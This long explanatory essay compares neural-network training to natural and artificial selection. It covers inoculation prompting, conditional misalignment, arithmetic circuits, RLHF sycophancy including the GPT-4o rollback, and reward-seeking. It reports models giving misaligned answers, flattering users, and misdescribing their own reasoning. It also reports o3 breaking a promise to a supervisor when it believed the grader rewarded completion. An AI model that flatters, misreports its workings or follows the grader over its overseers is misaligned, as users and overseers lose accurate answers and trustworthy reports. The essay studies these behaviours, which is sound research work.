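Two groups showed in 2025 that adding an instruction can change what a model learns from the same answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematical questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits into other conversations. The researchers then trained another copy on the same questions and answers, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When tested without this instruction, the second copy answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

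Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction lowers the loss on that word from 4.6 to 0.11. Nearly all of the remaining gradient then comes from the capitals.

The method also works when a model is trained on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misbehaviour when the researchers tested the model without that line, although the model still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction that did not mention any fault had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also found some misbehaviour after training a model on harmless data in which it professed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the same line to that data reduced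 the misbehaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in four settings. In one, they trained a small model on programs that pass the one test shown and fail on everything else. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without the request.

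They also found a way to predict which instructions would work, by measuring before training how strongly each one brought out the unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, this measure correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 with how well the instruction kept the model from learning the behaviour. The method failed for a model that had never learned to follow instructions. It also failed to predict some differences, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" working much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

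Although the instruction was part of the training data, the data did not settle the outcome, because the tests omitted the instruction and the data contained no examples of what to do without it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out such context can matter. Betley and colleagues had originally included a control in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Models trained on it seemed well behaved. But when Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions into a prompt about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

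In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which contained fish and were poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. The researchers could not have predicted from the data that the model would misbehave outside cookery, but they had reason to test prompts related to fish, because fish distinguished the bad recipes from the good ones.

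### Adding on a circle

In the experiments on coins and code, researchers worked out what a network had learned from its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues instead analysed the weights of a network that had learned to add. They found that it places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It combines the sines and cosines of the angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as

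cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added and *k* is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The right answer scores 1, but with a single circle some wrong answer always scores 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

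To check these roles, the researchers removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. If the circles had been only a pattern that the researchers read into the weights, deleting the rest should not have improved the network.

Another network can learn the same sums differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition that wraps round at 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version without the usual variation in attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different words. This version, whose attention was held constant, used a method they call the Pizza, which also puts the numbers on circles but takes the point halfway between two numbers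 and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. Both networks answered every sum correctly.

The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Zhong and colleagues' formula for the Pizza therefore multiplies the score by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)|, which is close to zero for such pairs. On the circle where *k* is 17, for instance, numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and the right answer gets less than 3 per cent of its highest possible score.

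The researchers tested this by making each network rely on one circle at a time. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as the formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Both networks give the same answers when intact, so someone who only wants the sum doesn't need to know which one produced it. The mechanism matters for predicting what happens when part of the network is missing, as it did for the networks that drew the same skull.

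Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one general procedure, in which each group of neurons picks out a set of nearby candidates and the sets overlap only at the right answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) agrees that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. The two still make different errors, since the same general procedure can be carried out in ways that fail differently.

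### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models are too large for anyone to analyse completely in this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. The researchers traced which features influenced an output and guessed the role of each from the texts in which it was active. They then suppressed or activated features in the model itself to see whether the output changed as those roles implied.

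When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. It contains features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and these indicate that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the explanation people usually give, that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A model trained on people's explanations can be expected to produce one like this, but the researchers found a different process inside. If they replaced the features for 6 and 9 with features for 1 and 1, a model that carried digits would have nothing to carry and should answer 82. A model that used the two paths should answer 92, the number ending in 2 that is closest to the rough estimate. The model's own account would therefore be a poor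 basis for predicting the effect of interfering with the calculation.

The features for 6 and 9 were also active in texts that were not about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements they helped predict when an observation would end, and in a list of references they helped predict a journal article's year from its volume number. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 and 9 there, the predicted number changed to match. Knowing the features' role in simple sums, the researchers could predict the effect of an intervention in a very different text.

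Predicting from such a circuit still uses the design stance, because the analyst assumes that each part will work as it is supposed to instead of multiplying out billions of weights. A part can also fail, as when the features for 6 and 9 are active and the answer ends in 4 instead of 5. Something has then gone wrong, even though every calculation with the weights was carried out correctly.

If the features developed because they helped predict numbers in text, they acquired these functions through training. That is a claim about how the features developed, and experiments on the finished model support it only indirectly.

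### Structure left over from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, warns against ignoring this history. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra compares researchers who examine only finished models to naturalists before Darwin, who thought birds fed cuckoo chicks out of hospitality. Some structures in a finished network may be vestigial, meaning that they helped earlier in training but now serve no purpose. Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to a single category, which seem to matter early in training and much less later.

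Modular addition is a clear example of structure outlasting its usefulness. Nanda and colleagues compared saved versions of their network and found that the circuit for addition developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Weight decay removed most of the memorised answers only afterwards. Someone who examined the network just before this removal would have found two mechanisms for the same sums, the circuit and the memorised answers.

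Zhong and colleagues may have found a more lasting example. Each of the three main circles in their Pizza network had a companion, which placed numbers from opposite sides of the main circle close together. The main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy and the companions alone 16.7 per cent, even though the companions look ideal for remedying the method's weakness. The researchers conjecture that the companions formed early to correct the main circles' mistakes, and that weight decay later left them with hardly any influence. They did not test this by following the circles through training.

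An analyst who inferred the companions' role from their shape would get the role right but overestimate the effect of removing them. Unlike a spandrel, they probably once had a purpose. "Serves nothing" may also be too strong here. The network got every sum right with all six circles, and 0.3 per cent of its 3,481 possible sums is about ten, so the companions could still decide a few rare cases while making almost no difference on average.

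Researchers can also mistake a working part for clutter by using the wrong tool. Networks that learned to multiply seemed to use a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an analysis suited only to addition. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition when numbers are written as powers. If numbers wrap round at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed a few clear frequencies, as in the networks that add.

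### Is this prediction or only description?

A sceptic may object that predicting a network from the function it has learned only describes its behaviour after the fact. On this view, we can't use the claim that a network will do what it has learned to do to predict anything, because the claim can never be wrong. Anyone who has the network can also run it and see what it does.

This is a good objection to treating the complete mapping from inputs to outputs as the design. It does not apply to a claim about a mechanism, which is much shorter than the mapping and can turn out to be false. Langosco and colleagues thought of "move right" after watching agents ignore coins, but they then tested it on a new case, a wall that agents could pass through, where an agent that sought walls would have stopped. The Pizza formula also implied which sums a damaged network would get wrong.

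A mechanism can support predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet. McCracken and colleagues derived from their general procedure that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of *n*, the number at which the sums wrap round. Raising *n* from 64 to 4,096, a 64-fold increase, should therefore only roughly double the number of frequencies. They trained networks with values of *n* that spanned several orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves fitted the results very closely. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. It predicts that a network built so that it cannot easily depart from those circles will skip the long period of memorising, and it reports that such networks did learn faster.

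Running the network also cannot replace understanding it, because nobody can try every prompt. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes would have passed any test that did not mention the sea. Testers who know what a behaviour depends on know which prompts to try.

The sceptic is right that these predictions usually come late. Developers choose the objective and the data before training begins, but researchers could find a circle or a two-path adder in a network only after training it. Even Nanda and colleagues, who understood their small network thoroughly, could not predict when it would stop memorising and start to add. The known mechanisms also cover only a fraction of what large models do. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

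## Selective breeding as a model of training on human feedback

Breeders greatly changed dogs, pigeons and sheep without knowing how inheritance works. Developers who train a chatbot on people's judgements are in much the same position, since they can interpret only a fraction of what happens inside it. Biologists can predict the results of breeding, including some side effects, from measurements breeders make without looking inside the animal. If training on human feedback is similar enough to breeding, we should be able to predict its effects on a chatbot in a similar way.

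### Breeding with and without a plan

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished two ways people change their animals. In methodical selection, a breeder has a standard in mind, such as a pigeon with a very short beak, and pairs the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals with no plan to alter the breed. Someone who keeps pointers, for example, just wants good dogs, but breeding from the best ones changes the breed over many generations.

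Darwin's clearest example of unconscious selection is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Buckley and Burgess, had each bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either of them of bringing in other sheep, yet the two flocks had come to look like different varieties. In his 1868 book on domestication, Darwin added that unconscious selection blends into deliberate selection.

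In unconscious selection, owners have a reason in mind for each choice, such as keeping a dog because it hunts well, but no one has a reason in mind for the resulting change in the breed. Dennett's Martians could therefore be right that people had shaped an animal but wrong that anyone had wanted it to turn out that way.

Breeders also change features they are not paying attention to. Darwin noted that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth. He called this "correlation of growth" and attributed it to "mysterious laws" that tie one part of the body to another. He changed the term to "correlated variation" in the 1869 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, according to Darwin Online's comparison of the editions.

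### The breeder's equation

Geneticists later put numbers on both effects. The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will move in one generation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole flock. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on. *R* is the resulting change in the flock's average. Suppose a flock's beaks average 20 mm, the breeder chooses birds that average 16 mm, and the heritability is 0.5. Then *S* is −4 mm, *R* is −2 mm, and the next generation's beaks will average 18 mm.

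The correlated response is the change in a second trait that the breeder ignored:

*CR* = (*G*<sub>xy</sub>/*P*<sub>x</sub>)*S*

*P*<sub>x</sub> is the variance of the chosen trait, and *G*<sub>xy</sub> is its genetic covariance with the other trait, which measures how much the same genes affect both. If the variance of beak length is 4 mm² and its genetic covariance with foot length is 1 mm², the feet will become 1 mm shorter, even though no one measured them. Both formulas are special cases of Lande's equation in which selection acts on a single trait.

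Breeders can estimate heritability and covariance beforehand by comparing relatives, so these are real forecasts, at least for a few generations.

### Hens in cages, foxes on farms

In the 1990s William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, showed that the result of breeding can depend on whether the breeder selects individuals or groups. Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen can lay well partly by keeping its cage-mates from the food.

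Suppose that in a cage of nine peaceful hens, each lays 250 eggs per year. In a cage of nine with one bully, the bully lays 270 but the other eight lay only 240 each. A breeder who picks the best individual layer picks the bully, but one who compares whole cages rejects the bully's cage because it produced 2,190 eggs instead of 2,250.

Muir kept sisters together in cages, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected whole families based on how each cage performed. Between the second and third generations, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent. Over the whole experiment, yearly egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer. Far more hens died under similar conditions in a commercial strain bred by choosing good individual layers. Muir and the commercial breeders both wanted eggs, but they got very different hens because he compared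 families and they compared individuals.

The most famous case of correlated change is less secure. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. But in 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, not the wild. Their ancestors had lived on farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and some of the supposed by-products, such as white patches, already existed there.

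The foxes did become tamer, but the critique weakens the claim that selection for tameness also caused the spots and floppy ears. Genetic drift can also make rare traits common. Attributing a chatbot's odd habit to training on human feedback likewise requires checking how common the habit was before that training.

### From animals to answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop of writing answers, rating them and making the higher-rated ones more likely. Each part has a counterpart in breeding:

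| Breeding | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|
| Animals that differ from one another | Different answers from one model to the same prompt |
| The breeder's choice of animals | Raters' choices between answers |
| An assistant who has learned the breeder's taste | The reward model, a network that predicts raters' choices |
| Breeding from the chosen animals | An update that makes high-scoring answers more probable |
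| The next generation | The updated model's answers |

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, partly because a model that drifts too far can find strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − *β* × Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)]

Here *p*₀(*a*) is the original share of answer *a* among the model's answers to a prompt, *p*(*a*) is its new share, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the same measure of divergence that appeared in the loss for next-word prediction.

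To find the best shares, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from answer *b* to answer *a*. This raises the average reward in proportion to *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*), and raises the penalty in proportion to *β* times the difference between ln [*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)] and ln [*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)]. At the optimum the two must balance for every pair of answers, which gives

*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*)

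Each answer's new share is its old share multiplied by exp(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer when people show it their work, and *β* is 0.1:

| Answer | Old share | Reward | Old share × exp(reward/0.1) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 74 | 0.07 |
| Flattering and accurate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 894 | 0.85 |
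| Flattering and inaccurate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.08 |

Flattery rises from 50 to 93 per cent of answers, though nobody asked for it. Accuracy also rises, from 80 to 92 per cent, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increase in flattery.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for flattery among raters. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))). With rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, raters would prefer the flattering accurate answer to the blunt one only 57 per cent of the time. With a *β* of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the blunt one by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. With a *β* of 1, it would multiply them by only 1.35, and flattery would rise to only 56 per cent.

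The problem is worse when the user's plan is bad, because no answer can then be both flattering and accurate. If only the other two kinds of answer are available, in the same proportions as before, inaccurate flattery rises from 29 to 52 per cent. Although the model becomes more accurate on average, it becomes less accurate with the people who most need to hear that they are wrong.

In Sober's terms, this is selection for flattery, not just selection of it. The two accurate answers differ only in tone, so tone caused the difference in reward. The process resembles the breeding of pointers more than the shrinking of pigeons' feet, because the raters responded to the trait itself, one answer at a time, without intending to make the model a flatterer.

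### Sycophancy before and after feedback

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed a large set of human choices between two answers. A match with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such answers higher too. This supports the first step of the breeding model, that the people choosing favour the trait.

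The link between raters' preferences and the trained model's behavior is less straightforward. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more and more strictly by a reward model's score, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had found that large models often repeated a user's views back even before any training on human feedback. As with the foxes' white patches, the trait existed before selection began. The reweighting formula allows for this, because an answer's new share depends on its old share as well as its reward. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore doesn't show, by itself, what feedback did.

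An accident at OpenAI shows the change more directly. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

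A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives a blunt answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10 per cent of the total reward, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.72. If they make up 20 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.70. In either case, reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference.

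The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval. This amounted to a second round of selection by the same taste. Similarly, a breeder who liked the bullying hen's egg count would have learned nothing about its bullying by counting its eggs again.

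Muir's results suggest comparing something larger than a single answer. A person who gives a thumbs-up rates a reply as they read it, when flattery is pleasant and has not yet done any harm. Ratings of whole conversations, or of how a decision turned out a month later, would count some of the harm, as comparing whole cages did. Such ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and users may not know which advice led to which outcome.

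OpenAI's account fits the breeding model well, but it is a company's early diagnosis of a failure with several possible causes. Finding out how much the user ratings contributed would require repeating the training without them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects", a general point that Darwin might have put in much the same way.

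### Traits that nobody rewarded

Training may also spread a trait that raters do not respond to, as breeding for short beaks spreads small feet. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They apply the Price equation to a model's answers, defining an answer's fitness as the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A sycophantic answer is still sycophantic after an update, so the equation's second term is zero, and the change in a trait's average level equals the trait's covariance with fitness. In the flattery example, the three fitnesses are about 0.14, 2.84 and 0.38, and their covariance with flattery is 0.43, which equals the rise in its average level from 50 to 93 per cent.

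Their opening example is the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. They present the tail as a trait that goes along with success without causing it. But they also report that when a biologist glued extra length to some males' tails, those males attracted more mates. This is the kind of experiment Lewens proposed with green polar bears. The result suggests selection for long tails, at least in mating.

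A similar doubt applies to one of their experiments. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice sums with four options and rewarded it only for correct answers. Prompts included hints, such as "Another person suggested D", and they varied how often the hints were right. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Versions trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while those trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, were hardly influenced.

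Predicting this required knowing the data as well as the fact that correct answers were rewarded. The hint was right half the time, while guessing among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time, so copying the hint earned more reward than guessing on any question the model could not reliably solve. Like the small dark moving thing for the frog, the hint was a cue that often led to success. Pigeons' small feet are a poor comparison, because they never helped a bird win the breeder's favour.

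Two other experiments are closer to Darwin's correlation. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave every possible answer a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a label that had no effect on reward but was more common among good answers. The label spread during training, but declined when they made it more common among bad answers.

They then followed 15 features of a language model's internal activity while it trained on mathematical word problems. Before training, five of these features tended to be active in correct answers, five in wrong ones, and five had almost no relation to correctness. The first group generally became more active and the second less active, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates, while the third changed little. The correlations before training therefore predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Breeders make the same kind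 of forecast about traits correlated with the one they select for, although some of these features may well have helped to produce correct answers rather than merely accompanying them.

The Price equation itself makes no such forecasts, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting for changes that have already happened. They report a correlation of 0.98 between its results and the measured changes in the 15 features, but they calculated the fitnesses from the model's probabilities after each update. Since the equation is true by definition, the match shows that they measured carefully.

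They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that show an unwanted trait. With a penalty of 0.3 for flattery, the three rewards in the earlier example become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Flattery then falls to about 40 per cent of answers instead of rising to 93 per cent, and accuracy reaches 97 per cent. But developers must know about the trait and be able to measure it. Before April 2025, OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the tests it required for release.

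### Learning what the judge wants

Unlike a pigeon bred for a short beak, which knows nothing of the breeder's preferences, a language model is trained on text about how developers train language models. It may learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

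Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who value honesty. Those for the other reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example.

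The grader and the leaders must have conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties probably agreed. A model that did what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please the user. When the two disagree, the model can please only one of them.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The results were:

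| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. In 14 sets of coding tests that involved harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, company leaders or invented EU laws. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not just become more suggestible.

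A breeder would say that following the grader became more common because it earned reward on many tasks. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain the different results, but it does show that one cannot assume a model is a reward-seeker just because it had this kind of training.

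Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for such differences. It splits the change in a trait's frequency into the parts caused by each pressure. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start arbitrarily rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

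Varying the training environments might favor general strategies over habits that work in only one environment. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. A local habit starts with odds of 0.1, and a general strategy starts with odds of 0.001. After 1,000 updates in a single environment where both work, the odds of each have grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the habit's odds are still 100 times the general strategy's. If the developers instead spread the 1,000 updates over 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced only ten times and its odds rise to 0.11, while the general strategy is reinforced all 1,000 times and its odds rise to 21.

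This argument applies to honestly trying to do what the user wants as well as to reward-seeking, because both work in many environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and notes that techniques such as inoculation prompting can make training favour good motivations almost as much. Which motivation becomes common depends partly on how common each was at the start and partly on the tasks where they lead to different behaviour. On tasks where the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, a reward-seeker will score higher than an honest model.

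Researchers could test the prediction about variety by training copies of one model on either a few kinds of task or many, with the same amount of computing for each, and then comparing them using Højmark and colleagues' method. Comparing o3 with Olmo cannot replace this experiment, because they differ in more than the variety of their training tasks.

### Where the comparison fails

A written breed standard guides only the breeder, whereas developers can use a written standard in the training itself. *An Introduction to Character Training*, in the RLHF Book, explains that Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in May 2023, with principles drawn partly from the UN Declaration of Human Rights, and that the training process samples from those principles to generate data. An analyst can use such a document to help predict the model's behavior, and has nothing equivalent for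 a flock of sheep. The document is not enough by itself, since OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic.

Breeders remove animals from the breeding stock, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights that produced an answer. This difference matters less in reinforcement learning, because the model learns only from answers it has produced, so developers, like breeders, have to wait for a useful variant to appear. In Soubki and colleagues' simulation, a trait could not spread unless some answer showed it. But developers can also write the answer they want and train the model on it directly, while breeders have no way to produce an animal from a description.

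The judge may also be another model. A breeder's taste comes from outside the flock, but a language model that grades answers may have learned from text similar to that used to train the model it grades, and may share its faults. To predict the result of training, an analyst then has to study the grader's own preferences, because they can differ from those of the people who wrote its instructions.

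The most serious difference is that answers do not reproduce independently. A pigeon fancier who selects among pouters does not change his fantails, because the two breeds have separate descendants. A chatbot's answers all come from the same weights, so an update that rewards flattery about essays can also change its answers about medicine. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict how far the flattery will spread. To find out, developers have to test the trained model on prompts where nobody rewarded flattery, much as researchers tested models fine-tuned on insecure code.

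## What a language model is for

Anyone who takes the design stance towards a chatbot has to say what it is for. There are four common answers, and each has its own test:

- It is for what pretraining selected for, which is predicting the next word. The test is whether a feature of the model lowered the loss on existing text.
- It is for what its whole training history selected for. The test also covers what earned reward, or matched the examples, in every later stage.
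- It is for what its developer intends. The test is what the developer has said or written.
- It is for what people do with it. The test is which tasks they give it and how well it does them.

The answers often agree. When someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is the most likely next word, raters prefer it, the developer wants it, and the user needs it. The answers differ more when a model writes something fluent but false.

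### Play-Doh and WD-40

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that it is "an engineering fact" that language models do next-word prediction. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) treat this as a clear statement of the view that the models do nothing else, and argue against that view.

They begin by asking why someone who says a language model only predicts words doesn't say instead that it only crunches numbers, since everything it does is also arithmetic. The natural reply is that pretraining rewarded the network for predicting words, and the arithmetic was a means to that. But developers then train the model again to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes, so by the same reasoning it is now for those things too.

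Grzankowski and colleagues hold that redesigning a thing for a new use gives it a new purpose, but that use alone does not. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues consider it still "just a water displacer". Chatbots are like Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to suit what users want.

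Dennett, who thought that neither inventors nor users have the final say, would probably call WD-40 a lubricant because it lubricates well. Millikan's point about feathers also counts against the example. If people with squeaky hinges buy much of the WD-40 sold, the fact that it lubricates helps explain why the company still makes it, even if the formula has never changed. Similarly, a developer may keep selling a version of a model because programmers like it. What users do with a model can therefore become part of its selection history without retraining.

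The argument shows that a chatbot has acquired new purposes, but it may still have its original purpose of predicting text. Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, could presumably still clean wallpaper, and o1 still did better when the right answer was likely text.

### Words and sentences, genes and genomes

In their other argument, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next word" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins, and later Dennett, popularized. On that view, selection acts only on genes. But some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though this disrupts their genome. To understand such cases, biologists have to consider selection on both the gene and the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors,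 such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that in both cases people wrongly assume that explaining how something is put together explains everything about it. A model assembles its answer word by word, but the words also form coherent sentences and paragraphs. To choose the next word well, the model must use many earlier words and what it has learned about how words go together. They conclude that the model is a device for mapping these connections as well as for predicting the next word.

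One thought experiment compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with another trained to give baking advice. Both predict next words, so next-word prediction cannot explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but is little help with whisking an egg. This is a good objection to explaining a model by its objective alone, but someone who holds the "just next word" view can reply that both models are next-word predictors trained on different text.

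The comparison with genomes fits some stages of training better than others. In pretraining, the total loss is a sum of losses on single words, so a grasp of grammar or plot lowers the loss only by improving predictions of words. The map of connections is then part of how the model works, as gears are part of how a clock works, and doesn't give the model a further purpose. In reinforcement learning, a rater scores a whole joke, so the joke succeeds or fails as a whole, and an unlikely word can become more probable because it made the joke funny. Grzankowski and colleagues also appeal to the likeness between reinforcement learning and natural selection. That likeness supports looking at the whole training history, but it does little to show that a model fresh from pretraining is for anything besides predicting text.

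### Shanahan's clarifications

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies that the earlier paper was never meant to reduce chatbots to next-word prediction. That paper said that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-word prediction, and Shanahan would now write "cast as". Shanahan dislikes philosophical claims about what a thing really is and prefers to ask when a word is appropriate.

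What a language model is for depends largely on what the phrase "language model" refers to. The bare-bones model, as Shanahan calls it, only gives probabilities for the next token and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A simple chatbot also draws words from those probabilities and takes turns with the user. Developers can then add images, web searches, the ability to run code, or a robot body. Shanahan thinks that talk of beliefs becomes more appropriate with each addition. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to something that adjusts what it says after finding something out, and a simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water.

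This removes part of the disagreement, because one side was describing a component and the other a product. But later training also changes the component. The network inside a finished chatbot still returns a probability for every possible next word, though these probabilities are no longer its best estimates of how a document from the internet would continue. Grzankowski and colleagues' argument about changing purposes therefore applies to the network itself as well.

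### Are a model's internal states about the world?

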